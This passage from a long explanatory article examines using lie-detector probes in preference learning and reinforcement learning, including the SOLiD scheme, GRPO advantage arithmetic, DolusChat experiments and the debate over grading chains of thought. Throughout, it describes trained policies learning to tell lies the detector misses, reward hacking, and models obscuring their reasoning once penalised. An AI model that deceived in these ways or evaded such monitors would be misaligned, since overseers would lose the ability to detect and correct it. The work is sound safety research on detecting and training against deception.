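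They compared this reward with a lottery that ignored the list and rewarded honest answers at random 77% of the time. The average reward was the same at the start, but all four runs under the checker ended 68–85% honest, while all four under the lottery ended at 1% or less. Because the checker rewarded better lists, the model's success rate rose to about 87%, and honesty began to earn more than bluffing before the policy had stopped giving honest answers. When honesty earned only 80% as much as bluffing at the start, it collapsed under the checker too.

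The deterrence condition therefore has to hold throughout training, as the policy changes. In this case, training improved the honest answers. But a policy trained against a detector may instead get better at lying, which lowers the detection probability p and can make an initially adequate scheme fail.

A developer can try to establish honesty by rewarding it heavily at first and reducing the reward later. In three runs, a model prepared this way stayed at least 67% honest at a reward level where the same model without preparation fell to between 4% and 15%. But the preparation had raised the model's success rate enough for honesty to remain the better-rewarded option. In another run, a prepared model received only 90% as much reward for honesty as for bluffing, and its honesty fell from 98% to 49% over 80 steps and was still falling. This suggests that heavy auditing early in training won't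 keep a model honest for long if the audit rate later drops below what deterrence requires.

### Why GRPO limits the penalty

Standard GRPO also changes the size of each penalty before the policy learns from it. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from an answer's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. The result, the answer's *advantage*, determines how strongly the update favours or discourages that answer. A huge penalty increases the standard deviation, so the algorithm divides by a larger number.

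Suppose that G − 1 answers in a group of G earn the same reward and the remaining one earns x less.

- The group's average is x/G below the common reward.
- The penalised answer is x(G − 1)/G below the average, and each of the others is x/G above it.
- The average squared distance from the average is x²(G − 1)/G², so the standard deviation is x√(G − 1)/G.

Dividing the penalised answer's distance by the standard deviation gives

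−[x(G − 1)/G] / [x√(G − 1)/G] = −√(G − 1).

The penalty x cancels, so in a group of eight, the size that Cundy and Gleave use, the penalised answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, whether x is 3 or 3 million. These figures use the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it for GRPO. Some programs use a slightly different formula, which makes the lowest possible advantage −(G − 1)/√G for a group of G answers, or −2.47 for eight. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives the same limit.

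Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, saw the same cancellation when training models on household tasks in a text-based game. The models received a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt at a task failed, the bonus was the main difference left within the group, and the division magnified it. The models learned to predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Making the bonus ten times smaller didn't help, but removing the division restored normal performance.

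As an example of how the limit affects an audit scheme, suppose a group of eight answers contains four truthful ones and four lies that score higher than the truthful ones when unaudited, and the penalty is unlimited. If the reviewer audits none of the lies, each gets an advantage of +1, for a total of +4. If she audits one, it gets −2.65 and the other three get +0.38 each, for a total of −1.51. With two, three or four audited, the total is −2.31, −3.10 or −4. At an audit rate of 25%, she audits none of the four lies in 32% of such groups, and the average total is just below zero. At much lower rates, training reinforces lying.

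| Loss if caught, as a multiple of the gain | Audit rate under the deterrence condition | Audit rate with GRPO's division |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 32% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% |
| 100 | 1% | 25% |
| Unlimited | Close to zero | 25% |

The right-hand column was calculated for this illustration and does not come from a published result or a training run. It assumes that the penalties go directly into the group's rewards and that the answers are otherwise identical.

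By the same arithmetic, the last few lies are the hardest to remove. If only one of the eight answers is a lie, its advantage is +2.65 when the reviewer skips it and −2.65 when she catches it, so she must audit more than half of the answers to discourage it. With unlimited penalties and a 30% audit rate, training would push a policy that lies half the time towards honesty, then push it back towards lying once lies had become rare.

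The division favours the answer that usually wins over the one that earns more on average. This is clearest in groups of two, where only the sign of the difference in reward survives, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. When audits are rare, the lie wins most comparisons, so the division favours lying. It can also favour honesty, as in the logic task, where the honest answer usually succeeded. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that, for one model there, honesty needed 1.3 times the bluff's reward without the division and would have needed only an equal reward with it.

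### Removing the limit

Some versions of GRPO leave out the division. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one, Dr. GRPO, that only subtracts the average. A lone caught lie then gets an advantage of −x(G − 1)/G, which grows with the penalty, and the deterrence condition applies again on average. Bottman and Oblomkov trained their models this way. Becker's rare, heavy penalties would still be a poor choice, because lying would increase the policy's reward for long stretches between occasional, very large corrections.

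Dropping the division can cause other problems. *GDPO* (2026) describes training a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. The model got the format right 76% of the time under standard GRPO, but never learned it without the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports the opposite with a learned reward model, where removing the division improved the quality and variety of the answers. A developer would have to test the change on the task at hand.

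The developer could also normalise each kind of reward separately, as *GDPO* does. If the developer then multiplied the normalised audit penalty by a weight, the weight wouldn't cancel, and a heavier penalty would again have more effect.

In SOLiD, the penalties affect the policy only through the preference labels that train the reward model. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, calculate that under these rewards an unflagged lie beats the truthful answer about 73% of the time and a flagged one about 12% of the time. A reviewer auditing lies at random would have to audit about 38% of them before lies lost most comparisons. An unlimited penalty would reduce this only to about 32%, because a caught lie can't do worse than lose every comparison.

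### Assigning trusted labels at random or by detector

In an appendix, Cundy and Gleave compare sending the reviewer only the answers that a detector flags with using the same number of trusted labels on answers chosen at random. They include the labels needed to train the detector, which matters when lies are rare. If only a tenth of answers are false, a reviewer has to read 30,000 to find 3,000 lies.

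The paper's example has 120,000 answers and a detector that catches 80% of lies. The detector wrongly flags 1% of truthful answers if its training data included 3,000 lies, and 5% if it included only 300. A truthful answer earns 1, so a scheme favours honesty if the average lie earns less than 1.

| Share of answers that are lies | Lies used to train the detector | Trusted labels | Share of answers audited if random | Average reward for a lie, random | Average reward for a lie, detector |
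|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 54,600 | 45.5% | 0.64 | −0.40 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 40,680 | 33.9% | 0.98 | −0.40 |
| 10% | 300 | 18,000 | 15% | 1.55 | −0.40 |

The table's rewards for random audits are calculated from the appendix's formula. The values printed in the appendix (−0.29, 0.24 and 1.475) do not match that formula, but the appendix's conclusions hold with either set. When half of the answers are lies, the detector needs so many labels that the same number of random audits would also deter lying. In the bottom row, only the detector makes lying unprofitable. Random audits would have to cover one in three answers, or 40,000, to deter lying. The detector deters it more strongly with 18,000 labels, although 5,400 of those go to truthful answers that it flagged by mistake.

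Cundy and Gleave state that the comparison assumes the model doesn't adapt to the detector. The average reward for a lie is 2 − 3τ, so the scheme stops deterring lies if the model finds wordings that bring τ below one third. At a τ of 20%, a lie would earn 1.4 on average.

Random and detector-directed labels also affect a policy that always lies differently. If the reviewer picks answers at random, chance alone determines which lies are caught, so over many groups the updates favour no particular wording. If a detector picks them, the caught lies share features that the uncaught ones lack. Training then favours the features of the uncaught lies, and the policy learns to evade the detector. Adding a few random labels to the detector's would show whether τ is falling, as random audits do for a tax office, but random labels deter lying by themselves only if there are enough of them.

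### Where the detector can act

SOLiD uses the detector only during labelling, before reinforcement learning begins. The detector scores a fixed set of stored answers, and those scores affect later training only through the reward model. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this arrangement because a policy can learn to evade a probe used inside the training loop. The policy can still exploit whatever the reward model has learned about lies that the detector misses, and the detector never scores new kinds of lies that the policy develops later.

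The developer could also rely on the detector alone, without a reviewer. In a variant called SOLiD-Defer, every flagged answer gets −1, even if it is true. This would save 48,600 trusted labels in the example where half of the answers are lies. But false positives now penalize honest answers, so the policy may learn to avoid truthful wordings that the detector tends to flag.

A detector can instead filter answers, so that the model trains only on those that pass. Papadatos and Freedman, whom Cundy and Gleave cite, used a probe for flattery to help choose the best of several candidate answers, and the chosen answers became less flattering. Filtering is simple, but it removes lies without penalising them. If half of the answers are lies and the detector has a τ of 80% and a φ of 1%, lies still make up about 17% of what remains. The only lies that the model then trains on are those that evaded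 the detector.

The most direct use is to put the detector's score into the reward. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes probes used this way. They spot invented names and facts as a model writes and grade its attempts to correct them. The detector can then judge every new answer, including lies unlike any stored example, and it costs far less than a reviewer. But the policy also gets far more information about the detector. In Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs, the policy wrote 150,000 answers and would have received a verdict on every one if the detector had been in the reward. If the reward uses the score itself rather than a yes-or-no verdict, even a lie that the detector catches earns more when its wording is slightly less suspicious.

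### Whose activations the probe reads

The developer can run a probe on activations from either the original model or the policy in training. To use the original model, the developer has a frozen copy read each answer, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Training can't alter the copy, so the policy can change its score only by changing what it writes. However, running a second model takes extra compute, and the probe may miss lies about facts the policy learned during training, because the original model's activations might show no sign of them.

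Reading the policy's own activations avoids both drawbacks, since they come from the network that wrote the answer. But every update changes them, so a probe that was accurate at the start can become miscalibrated even if the policy isn't trained to evade it. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before training to tell whether a puzzle's conclusion followed from the facts, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had since learned to bluff. Given one random puzzle whose conclusion followed and one whose conclusion didn't, the probe still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. But the scores had shifted, and with the original threshold the probe misjudged 55–98% of the puzzles on which the models had learned to bluff.

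A developer can correct such a shift by resetting the threshold or retraining the probe, which requires fresh trusted labels. Retraining seems to make little difference in SOLiD. Hollinsworth and colleagues normally apply the probe to the original model's activations. When they instead retrained it on the finished policy's activations, the share of answers that were undetected lies changed no more than it did between repeated runs.

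## Labelling training data with a lie detector

To test whether SOLiD produces honesty or evasion, Cundy and Gleave needed lies that they could always recognise. They built DolusChat, the set of about 65,000 cases that includes the chief financial officer's question about the app. Commercial language models wrote the cases, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In another case, a manager preparing for a board meeting asks how a project is going. The background facts say that focus groups found the project's output insensitive, but the deceptive answer reports excellent progress.

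### From stored answers to a trained policy

Cundy and Gleave set aside 5% of the cases for the final test and another 5% for the detector, a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the probe on 2,925 pairs of answers and used 325 more to choose its threshold. With a threshold that flags 0.1% of truthful answers, the probe catches about 68% of the dataset's own lies. With one that flags 1%, it catches about 91%. To catch more than 99%, it has to flag over 10% of truthful answers.

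The probe then scores both answers in each of the remaining 58,500 pairs. Flagged answers go to a trusted labeller, who prefers the truth. The rest go to a cheap labeller, who can't recognise a lie and tends to like it better. No people did this work. Cundy and Gleave simulated both labellers with the rewards from the earlier comparison with random audits: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. To turn rewards into choices, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

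chance that the lie wins = e^(lie's reward) / [e^(lie's reward) + e^(truth's reward)].

This gives the win rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues calculated, 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. The original paper gives 5% for a detected lie, which doesn't follow from its own rewards.

Cundy and Gleave then followed the classic recipe. They trained a copy of Llama to imitate the winning answers and used it as the reference model for the KL penalty. Then they trained a reward model on the labels and used GRPO to train the policy. In separate runs, they replaced these last two steps with DPO. They used GPT-4o, another language model, to classify the finished policies' answers as deceptive or not, and its classifications matched human labels 91% of the time.

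### How often the policies lied

Before any of this training, Llama lied in 22% of its answers. Cundy and Gleave checked some of these answers by hand and found that they were real lies, typically in cases where the background facts included outsiders forcing the assistant to lie, or where the lie was harmless.

With GRPO, honesty depended heavily on the detector's true positive rate (τ). The policies were mostly honest when τ was above 90%, but lied in more than 85% of their answers once it fell below about 75%. The exact turning point is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives figures nearer 60% or 70%. With DPO, lying increased only gradually as τ fell and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

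Cundy and Gleave examined three policies more closely, using 100 questions. The third column below gives the share of lies among the answers the labellers preferred, calculated from the win rates of 73% and 12%.

| Training method | Lies flagged during labelling (τ) | Lies among preferred answers | Lies among the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
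| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

A hundred answers are too few to say much about the difference between 8% and 15%, but 93% is clearly higher than both. Lies were far more common in this policy's answers than in the answers its labellers preferred, and nearly all of the policy's lies scored below the threshold that the detector had used during labelling. The policy had kept telling undetected lies through training, and they had come to dominate its answers.

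Many of them still scored well above truthful answers, though, so a developer could have caught them by lowering the threshold and accepting more false positives. This would have been less useful for the DPO policy. Its answers also scored higher than the dataset's truthful answers, but 85% of them were true, so most of the extra flags would have been false alarms.

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With τ around 68%, about 90% of the policy's answers were undetected lies when the penalty was weak, and lying fell towards zero as the penalty grew. With τ around 91%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. Under DPO with a similar detector, the policies lied in fewer than 10% of answers at every penalty strength Cundy and Gleave tried.

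### Why catching one lie in three is not enough

The 93% is puzzling because the detector seems to satisfy the deterrence condition easily. If detection were random, a lie would earn 2 − 3τ on average, and honesty would earn more whenever τ was above 1/3, as in the comparison with random audits. At τ = 57%, the average lie would earn only 0.29, compared with 1 for a truthful answer, so the policy should have learned to tell the truth.

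But a detector always gives the same answer the same score, so it catches some lies every time and never catches others. The 57% applies to the mixture of lies in DolusChat, and the policy can produce a different mixture. If only 5% of the policy's own lies would trigger the detector, they are worth 1.85 on average, nearly twice as much as the truth.

The policy's reward comes from the reward model, not the detector, so the reward model must have learned something about which lies go unflagged. Otherwise, it would have learned from the labels only that lies win 38% of comparisons when τ is 57%, and it would have scored lies below truthful answers. A reward model that could identify undetected lies perfectly would score them 1 point above truthful answers at any τ below 100%, because an undetected lie earns 2 points however rare such lies are.

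Raising τ still leaves undetected lies rewarded, but it gives the reward model fewer examples from which to learn this. Of the 58,500 lies in the labelled data, about 25,000 go undetected at a τ of 57%, about 2,900 at 95%, and fewer than 600 at 99%. When the policy turns out honest at a high τ, it is because the reward model failed to learn how highly some lies would have been rewarded. With more data or a better reward model, the same detector might produce a deceptive policy.

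Cundy and Gleave tested this by training a second kind of reward model directly on the rewards, which show whether each lie was detected. Ordinary preference labels are only a noisy signal of detection, since even an undetected lie loses 27% of its comparisons. With the second reward model, GRPO produced honest policies only when τ exceeded about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary one.

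Cundy and Gleave also measured how many undetected lies the better-informed model recognised. It recognised about 55% of them at a τ of 70%, about 35% at a τ of 88%, and almost none when τ was close to 100%. As τ rose from 70% to 88%, the policy's rate of lying fell from about 90% to about 25%. They doubt that a modest loss of recognition could cause such a large drop by itself.

The way GRPO balances reward against the KL penalty may account for some of the rest. Let β be the strength of the penalty. A policy that has reached the best balance can't gain by moving a little probability from one answer to another, so

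reward − β × ln(policy's probability / reference model's probability)

must be the same for every answer. It follows that if the reward model scores a lie d points above a truthful answer, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of lying by e^(d/β). Suppose the reference model tells one undetected lie for every nine truthful answers.

| Lie's score above the truth (d) | Lies in the best policy, β = 0.1 | Lies in the best policy, β = 0.5 |
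|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 23% |
| 1.0 | Over 99.9% | 45% |

At 0.1, the value that Cundy and Gleave normally used, a small change in what the reward model has learned can turn a mostly honest policy into a mostly deceptive one. They don't offer this explanation, and a real training run may stop well short of the best balance. But it fits both the sudden switch under GRPO and the strong effect of the KL penalty at a τ of 68%. The penalty has the same role as the price of the plumber's false books, since both reduce the gain from escaping detection.

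A model trained with DPO never receives a score for its own answers, so it can learn how often the labellers prefer lies but has little chance to learn which lies succeed. Its rate of lying therefore stays much closer to the share of lies among the preferred answers than a GRPO-trained model's does.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a τ above 90%, a training method with little exploration, and a strong KL penalty towards an honest reference model. They also recommend a monitor that is not used for labelling, which is the only one of these measures that would reveal whether the others had failed.

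### Larger models

SOLiD could work better or worse as models grow. A larger model's activations separate lies from truthful answers more cleanly, which improves the detector, but a larger reward model needs fewer examples to learn which lies go unflagged. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the experiment to Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They used a close variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy moved about equally far from its reference model.

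With τ at 99% during labelling, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from the smallest Llama policy and 14% of those from the largest. The largest model had only one run, but the downward trend for Llama was statistically significant even without it whenever τ was at least 80%. For Qwen, there was a clear trend only at the higher detection rates.

The 14% is the share of answers that were lies and went undetected at one fixed threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored all policies at this threshold to compare them fairly, counting a lie as detected only if the probe gave it a probability above 99.9% of being deceptive. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, that threshold caught about 80% of the dataset's lies. A detector set to catch 99% of them (a τ of 99%) flags answers at lower scores, so it would probably catch some of the 14%. The 14% leaves out any lies that scored above 99.9%,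 but these were fairly rare after training with a good detector.

The models also differed before training, when the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, partly because they made up facts, and the largest did so less than 20% of the time. These rates include lies that the detector would catch, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 34% and 14%. Still, the smallest model seems to have improved a great deal and the largest only a little. The trend therefore shows that larger models ended up more honest, but not that SOLiD does more for them.

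To see what was driving the results, Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored an undetected lie above a truthful answer. This preference weakened as τ rose, as one would expect if the reward model had fewer examples to learn from. When τ was 80% or less, the preference was stronger in larger reward models, so the worry that they would learn faster was justified. But larger reference models lied less, which compensated for the stronger preference. Across the training runs, the reward model's preference and the reference model's own lying predicted about equally well how often the final policy told undetected lies. Model size affects both, so this comparison can't establish how much each contributed.

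The detector also influences the reference model, because that model learns by imitating the preferred answers. By the same calculation as before, lies make up 36% of those answers when τ is 60% and 13% when it is 99%. In one 8-billion-parameter run at a τ of 70%, lying built up from stage to stage. Hollinsworth and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers from this run twice, once with the original instructions and once with stricter ones that also counted misleading omissions.

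| Stage | Deceptive answers, original instructions | Deceptive answers, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5% | 30% |
| After imitating the preferred answers | 39% | 47% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 74% |

The two sets of instructions produced different labels for 33 of the final policy's answers. A human annotator reviewed those answers without knowing which label came from which instructions, and sided with the stricter version in 28. The original paper's figures for trained policies may therefore be too low. Cundy and Gleave defined a deceptive answer as one that the context directly contradicts, and training seems to favour answers that fall just outside that definition.

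Even so, 57.5% is well below the 85% or more that Cundy and Gleave reported for detectors of roughly this quality. Lying also increased more gradually as τ fell. Hollinsworth and colleagues think these differences most likely arose because they handled the KL penalty differently and trained the reward model for two passes through the data instead of four. When they repeated the Llama runs with a fixed penalty strength, as in the original experiment, the rates of undetected lying hardly changed. That makes the shorter training the more plausible reason, which would fit the idea that these policies are honest because of what the reward model hasn't learned.

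### Detectors trained on other data

In all the results so far, the detector was trained on the same kind of cases it later labelled. A developer may have no labelled lies from the task and so need a detector trained on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried training detectors on two other datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts. The prompts in MASK pressure a model to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple statements, such as a claim that the daisy is the world's largest flower.

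The borrowed detectors led to about as few undetected lies as the original one, but they flagged many more truthful answers. The false positive rates (φ) below come from Hollinsworth and colleagues' summary of their work and apply when τ is 90%. The last column assumes, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 answers are lies, so the reviewer always has 9 flagged lies to read.

| Model family | Detector's training data | Truthful answers flagged (φ) | Answers in 100 that the reviewer reads |
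|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 9 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 12 |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 22 |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 11 |
| Qwen | MASK | 43–67% | 48–69 |

A borrowed detector still saves the reviewer most of the work with Llama, but with Qwen she might have to read more than two-thirds of the answers, and the detector would then help little. The comparison also makes borrowed detectors look better than they would in practice, because it measures τ on DolusChat. A developer with no labelled lies from the task couldn't tell whether a given threshold caught 90% of them or 50%.

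The same problem can occur when the questions stay the same but the answers come from a different author. Hollinsworth and colleagues had the Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive answers to the DolusChat questions, usually after instructing them to deceive, and kept the pairs that an automatic judge confirmed. A probe trained on the dataset's ready-made answers flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful answers at high settings of τ. Adding the model's own answers to the probe's training data reduced false positives again. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they were then about as low as in the original set-up, up to a τ of 90%.

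Matching the data controls the reviewer's workload but doesn't make a weak detector safe. When the probe and the training data both came from the model's own answers and τ was roughly 60%, the finished policies gave deceptive answers 84% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 78% of the time at 70 billion.

In the test set, 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive answers and 122 of the larger model's 2,928 came without any instruction to deceive. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the smaller model and 2% of those from the larger. At a detection rate of 9%, a lie would receive an average reward of 1.73 under SOLiD, so the rewards would encourage this kind of lie even if the policy never adapted to the detector.

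Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken. The lies it missed were subtle, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so some may hardly count as lies. But a τ measured on lies a model was asked to tell is weak evidence about the lies it tells unprompted, which are the ones a developer most wants to catch.

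### Punishing every flagged answer

SOLiD-Defer, the variant that gives every flagged answer −1, avoids the reviewer's workload, since the developer needs trusted labels only to train the detector. A truthful answer earns 1 if the detector passes it and −1 if the detector flags it, which averages 1 − 2φ. A lie still averages 2 − 3τ. If errors fall at random, honesty pays when

1 − 2φ > 2 − 3τ, or 3τ − 2φ > 1.

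An accurate detector meets this condition easily. With τ at 90%, honest answers score higher on average than lies as long as φ is below 85%, so even the worst of the borrowed detectors would meet it. With τ at 50%, φ has to be below 25%. False positives do less harm here than in the plumber's case because a flagged truthful answer loses 2 points and a flagged lie loses 3.

The condition has the same weakness as the threshold of one-third, because it treats errors as random. Cundy and Gleave point out that with a τ of 100% and many false positives, the best policy would tell the truth in wordings that the detector doesn't flag. They also worry that false positives give the reward model more information about how the detector works. In their first experiments with SOLiD-Defer, policies were mostly honest when τ was between 80% and 90%, but lying increased again above 90%. At 95%, one policy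 lied much more than the others.

Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this increase. In their runs, SOLiD-Defer and the full scheme both ended with about 10–20% undetected lies when τ was at least 90%. They also tried SOLiD-Defer with the detector trained on MASK. That detector wrongly flagged about half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers at a τ of 99%, but SOLiD-Defer still produced about as few undetected lies as the full scheme.

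A rough calculation suggests why so many false positives did so little damage. With nearly every lie flagged, half of the comparisons are between two flagged answers with the same reward, and the truthful answer wins half of those. In the other half, the truthful answer is not flagged and wins 88% of the time. The truthful answer therefore wins about 69% of all comparisons, so the labels are noisy but still favour honesty. In their summary, however, Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that different data could push false positives high enough for SOLiD-Defer to fall behind the full scheme.

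### What the experiments leave out

Every comparison in these experiments pairs a truthful answer with a deceptive one. Real labellers mostly compare answers that differ in other ways, such as clarity or usefulness. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that DolusChat has no measure of quality, which leaves the cheap labellers with nothing useful to add. If honesty were all that mattered, a developer could drop them and train on a small number of trusted labels. In practice, developers collect so many labels because they want these labellers' judgements of helpfulness. Neither team tested whether the trained policies remained good at other tasks.

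The simulated labellers are also simpler than real ones, because each sees only one answer. A person would normally see both answers side by side and might notice that they contradict each other, so real labellers could be harder to fool.

Earlier training had already encouraged honesty in the starting models, and the KL penalty kept the policies close to those models. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a strong penalty is practical for the most advanced models, whose developers use ever weaker penalties. Hollinsworth and colleagues reply in part that their policies moved about twice as far from the reference model as those in the final stage of one recent published training run. They accept that more aggressive training might move policies further.

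Another language model that reads the conversation may detect these lies better than a probe, because the evidence of every lie is in the text and easy to find. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect this result on DolusChat. Probes would be more valuable when detecting a lie requires information that is stored in the model but isn't in the text. Neither experiment included such cases, or models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

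Preference learning is also becoming a smaller part of training, as developers rely more on tasks whose answers a program can check. These tasks need no preference labels, so a developer who wanted to use a lie detector there would have to put it somewhere else, most obviously in the reward.

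## Deciding whether to reward a detector's score directly

A developer can easily put a detector's score into the reward by subtracting some multiple of it from the policy's other rewards. The more deceptive a denial about the faulty filter looks, the more reward it then loses, without any reviewer or preference label. OpenAI has a rule against doing this with one kind of monitor. Other researchers hope that detectors will eventually be reliable enough to train honest models this way.

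### The case against

A developer runs a detector partly to find out whether training is going wrong. Suppose a policy lies in 20% of its answers and the detector catches 80% of those lies (τ = 80%), so it flags 16% of answers, ignoring false positives. The developer then includes the detector's score in the reward, and after training the detector flags only 1% of answers. If it still catches 80% of lies, the policy now lies in about 1.25% of its answers. If training has reduced τ to 5%, the policy lies as often as before. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so after training on the score, the developer can no longer use the detector to tell them apart.

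The best-known evidence for this worry concerns the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor the chain of thought of a more advanced OpenAI model for *reward hacking*, earning the reward in a way the developer didn't intend, during programming tasks. This worked much better than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. But according to Hollinsworth and colleagues' summary of the results, penalising plans to reward-hack encouraged models to obscure their reasoning.

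OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) explains that a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning may leave out incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading chains of thought while it trains reasoning models. It included this rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its September 2026 guidelines on the evidence developers should assemble before they continue a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), OpenAI recommends that automated graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment but not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. The developer would then penalise the cheating itself and leave the reasoning ungraded, so that it can still be checked for signs of cheating.

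The same argument applies to probes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read the activations of OpenAI's models at every word or word fragment the models produce. The classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. If an alert points to a serious violation, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. A company already running such a system could reward models for low scores at almost no extra cost, but a lack of alerts would then be much less reassuring.

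OpenAI increasingly bases decisions on whether its monitors work. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it reports measuring a model's *monitorability*, or how reliably monitors recognise misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment. It has also proposed common limits on how capable models may become. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the criteria for passing the first limit would focus on monitorability, so a developer whose training had made its monitors unreliable might have to stop at that limit.

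### Breaking the rule by accident

Even companies that want to keep the chain of thought from graders evidently find it hard. OpenAI discovered in 2026 that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assesses the evidence and mentions that a similar mistake at Anthropic exposed the chain of thought in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three models. A smaller error of the same kind had already affected one of them, Opus 4.6, as Redwood describes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

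OpenAI thought the accident did little harm, mainly because showing graders the chain of thought made no easily measured difference to the scores they gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. Redwood agrees that this evidence rules out a large effect, and estimates that it removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

But both tests could miss a small effect. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the graded episodes, and a grader that marks it down only in those. The affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so this would happen about 15 times per million episodes. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which doesn't follow from its own percentages.) In a very large training run, that might teach the model to stop mentioning the desire. The rest of its reasoning would look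 the same, and the developer would never see the warning. Redwood puts the chance that the accident suppressed something like this at roughly 3%.

Redwood also doubts that hiding a model's reasoning from graders is enough to keep it reliable. Rewarding a model's outputs can still change how it reasons, and OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, whose reasoning may already be unreliable. These effects could easily matter more than accidentally grading a small amount of reasoning.

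### The case for

A developer who refuses to use the detector still needs another source of reward, and labellers who haven't read the log will favour a cheerful denial. A probe can use information in the model's activations that those labellers don't have.

The Deception Team at FAR.AI, the research organisation where Hollinsworth and Cundy work, discusses this possibility in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). The team argues that detectors that withstood optimisation could help train honest models, but concedes that "the research is not there yet". In one proposal, the developer asks the model whether it answered as the user would expect if fully informed, inserts "yes" as the model's reply, and checks whether a detector scores it as a lie. This might also expose answers that mislead without stating anything false. Nobody yet knows whether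 detectors work well enough on replies that the model did not generate.

The team expects probes to be harder for models to evade than monitors that read text. A model's internal representations support its other abilities, so suppressing them tends to make it less capable. Ordinary training also rewards outputs, which puts less pressure on the internals. The second point is a good reason to expect probes to keep working after training that doesn't use their scores, but it no longer applies once the reward depends on those scores.

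Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, even then, a strong enough KL penalty or a heavy enough weight on the probe's score stops the policy from learning to hide its deception.

Whether a lie earns more than the truth could depend on how heavily the developer weights the detector's score. Suppose a lie earns 1 more than the truth before the developer subtracts anything, and the most innocent-looking lie the policy can find still scores 0.05 higher on the detector than a truthful answer. If the developer subtracts 10 times the score, the lie's advantage falls to 0.5. At 20 times the score, it falls to zero. Raising the weight wouldn't have this effect with a yes-or-no verdict, because a lie just below the threshold would receive no penalty at any weight.

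But with the heavier weight, a truthful answer that happens to score 0.05 higher than usual also loses a full point. And no weight is enough if the policy can find a lie that scores as low as the truth.

To keep a working detector, the developer could follow Cundy and Gleave's advice and keep a second detector out of training. How well this works depends on how many of the same lies the two detectors miss. Suppose each catches 80 of 100 ordinary lies, and after training the policy tells only the kinds of lies that the first one misses. If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the second still catches 80% of these lies. But if the second also misses 16 of the 20 ordinary lies that the first misses, it catches only the other 4, so its τ falls to 20%. Two probes trained on the same examples may well miss many of the same lies.

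### Choosing among answers

A developer can also use the score without training the model on it, by having the model write several answers and picking the one that scores best. This approach is called *best-of-n*, and Papadatos and Freedman made early use of it in 2024 with their flattery probe.

Choosing the best of n answers makes any particular answer at most n times as likely. If a model uses some evasive wording once in 100,000 answers, picking from 32 candidates will produce it less than once in 3,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update can make the wording more common in the answers that the next update uses. Best-of-n therefore puts much less optimization pressure on the detector, but the sampling has to be repeated for every question and leaves the model unchanged.

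### Rewarding honesty when the grader knows the truth

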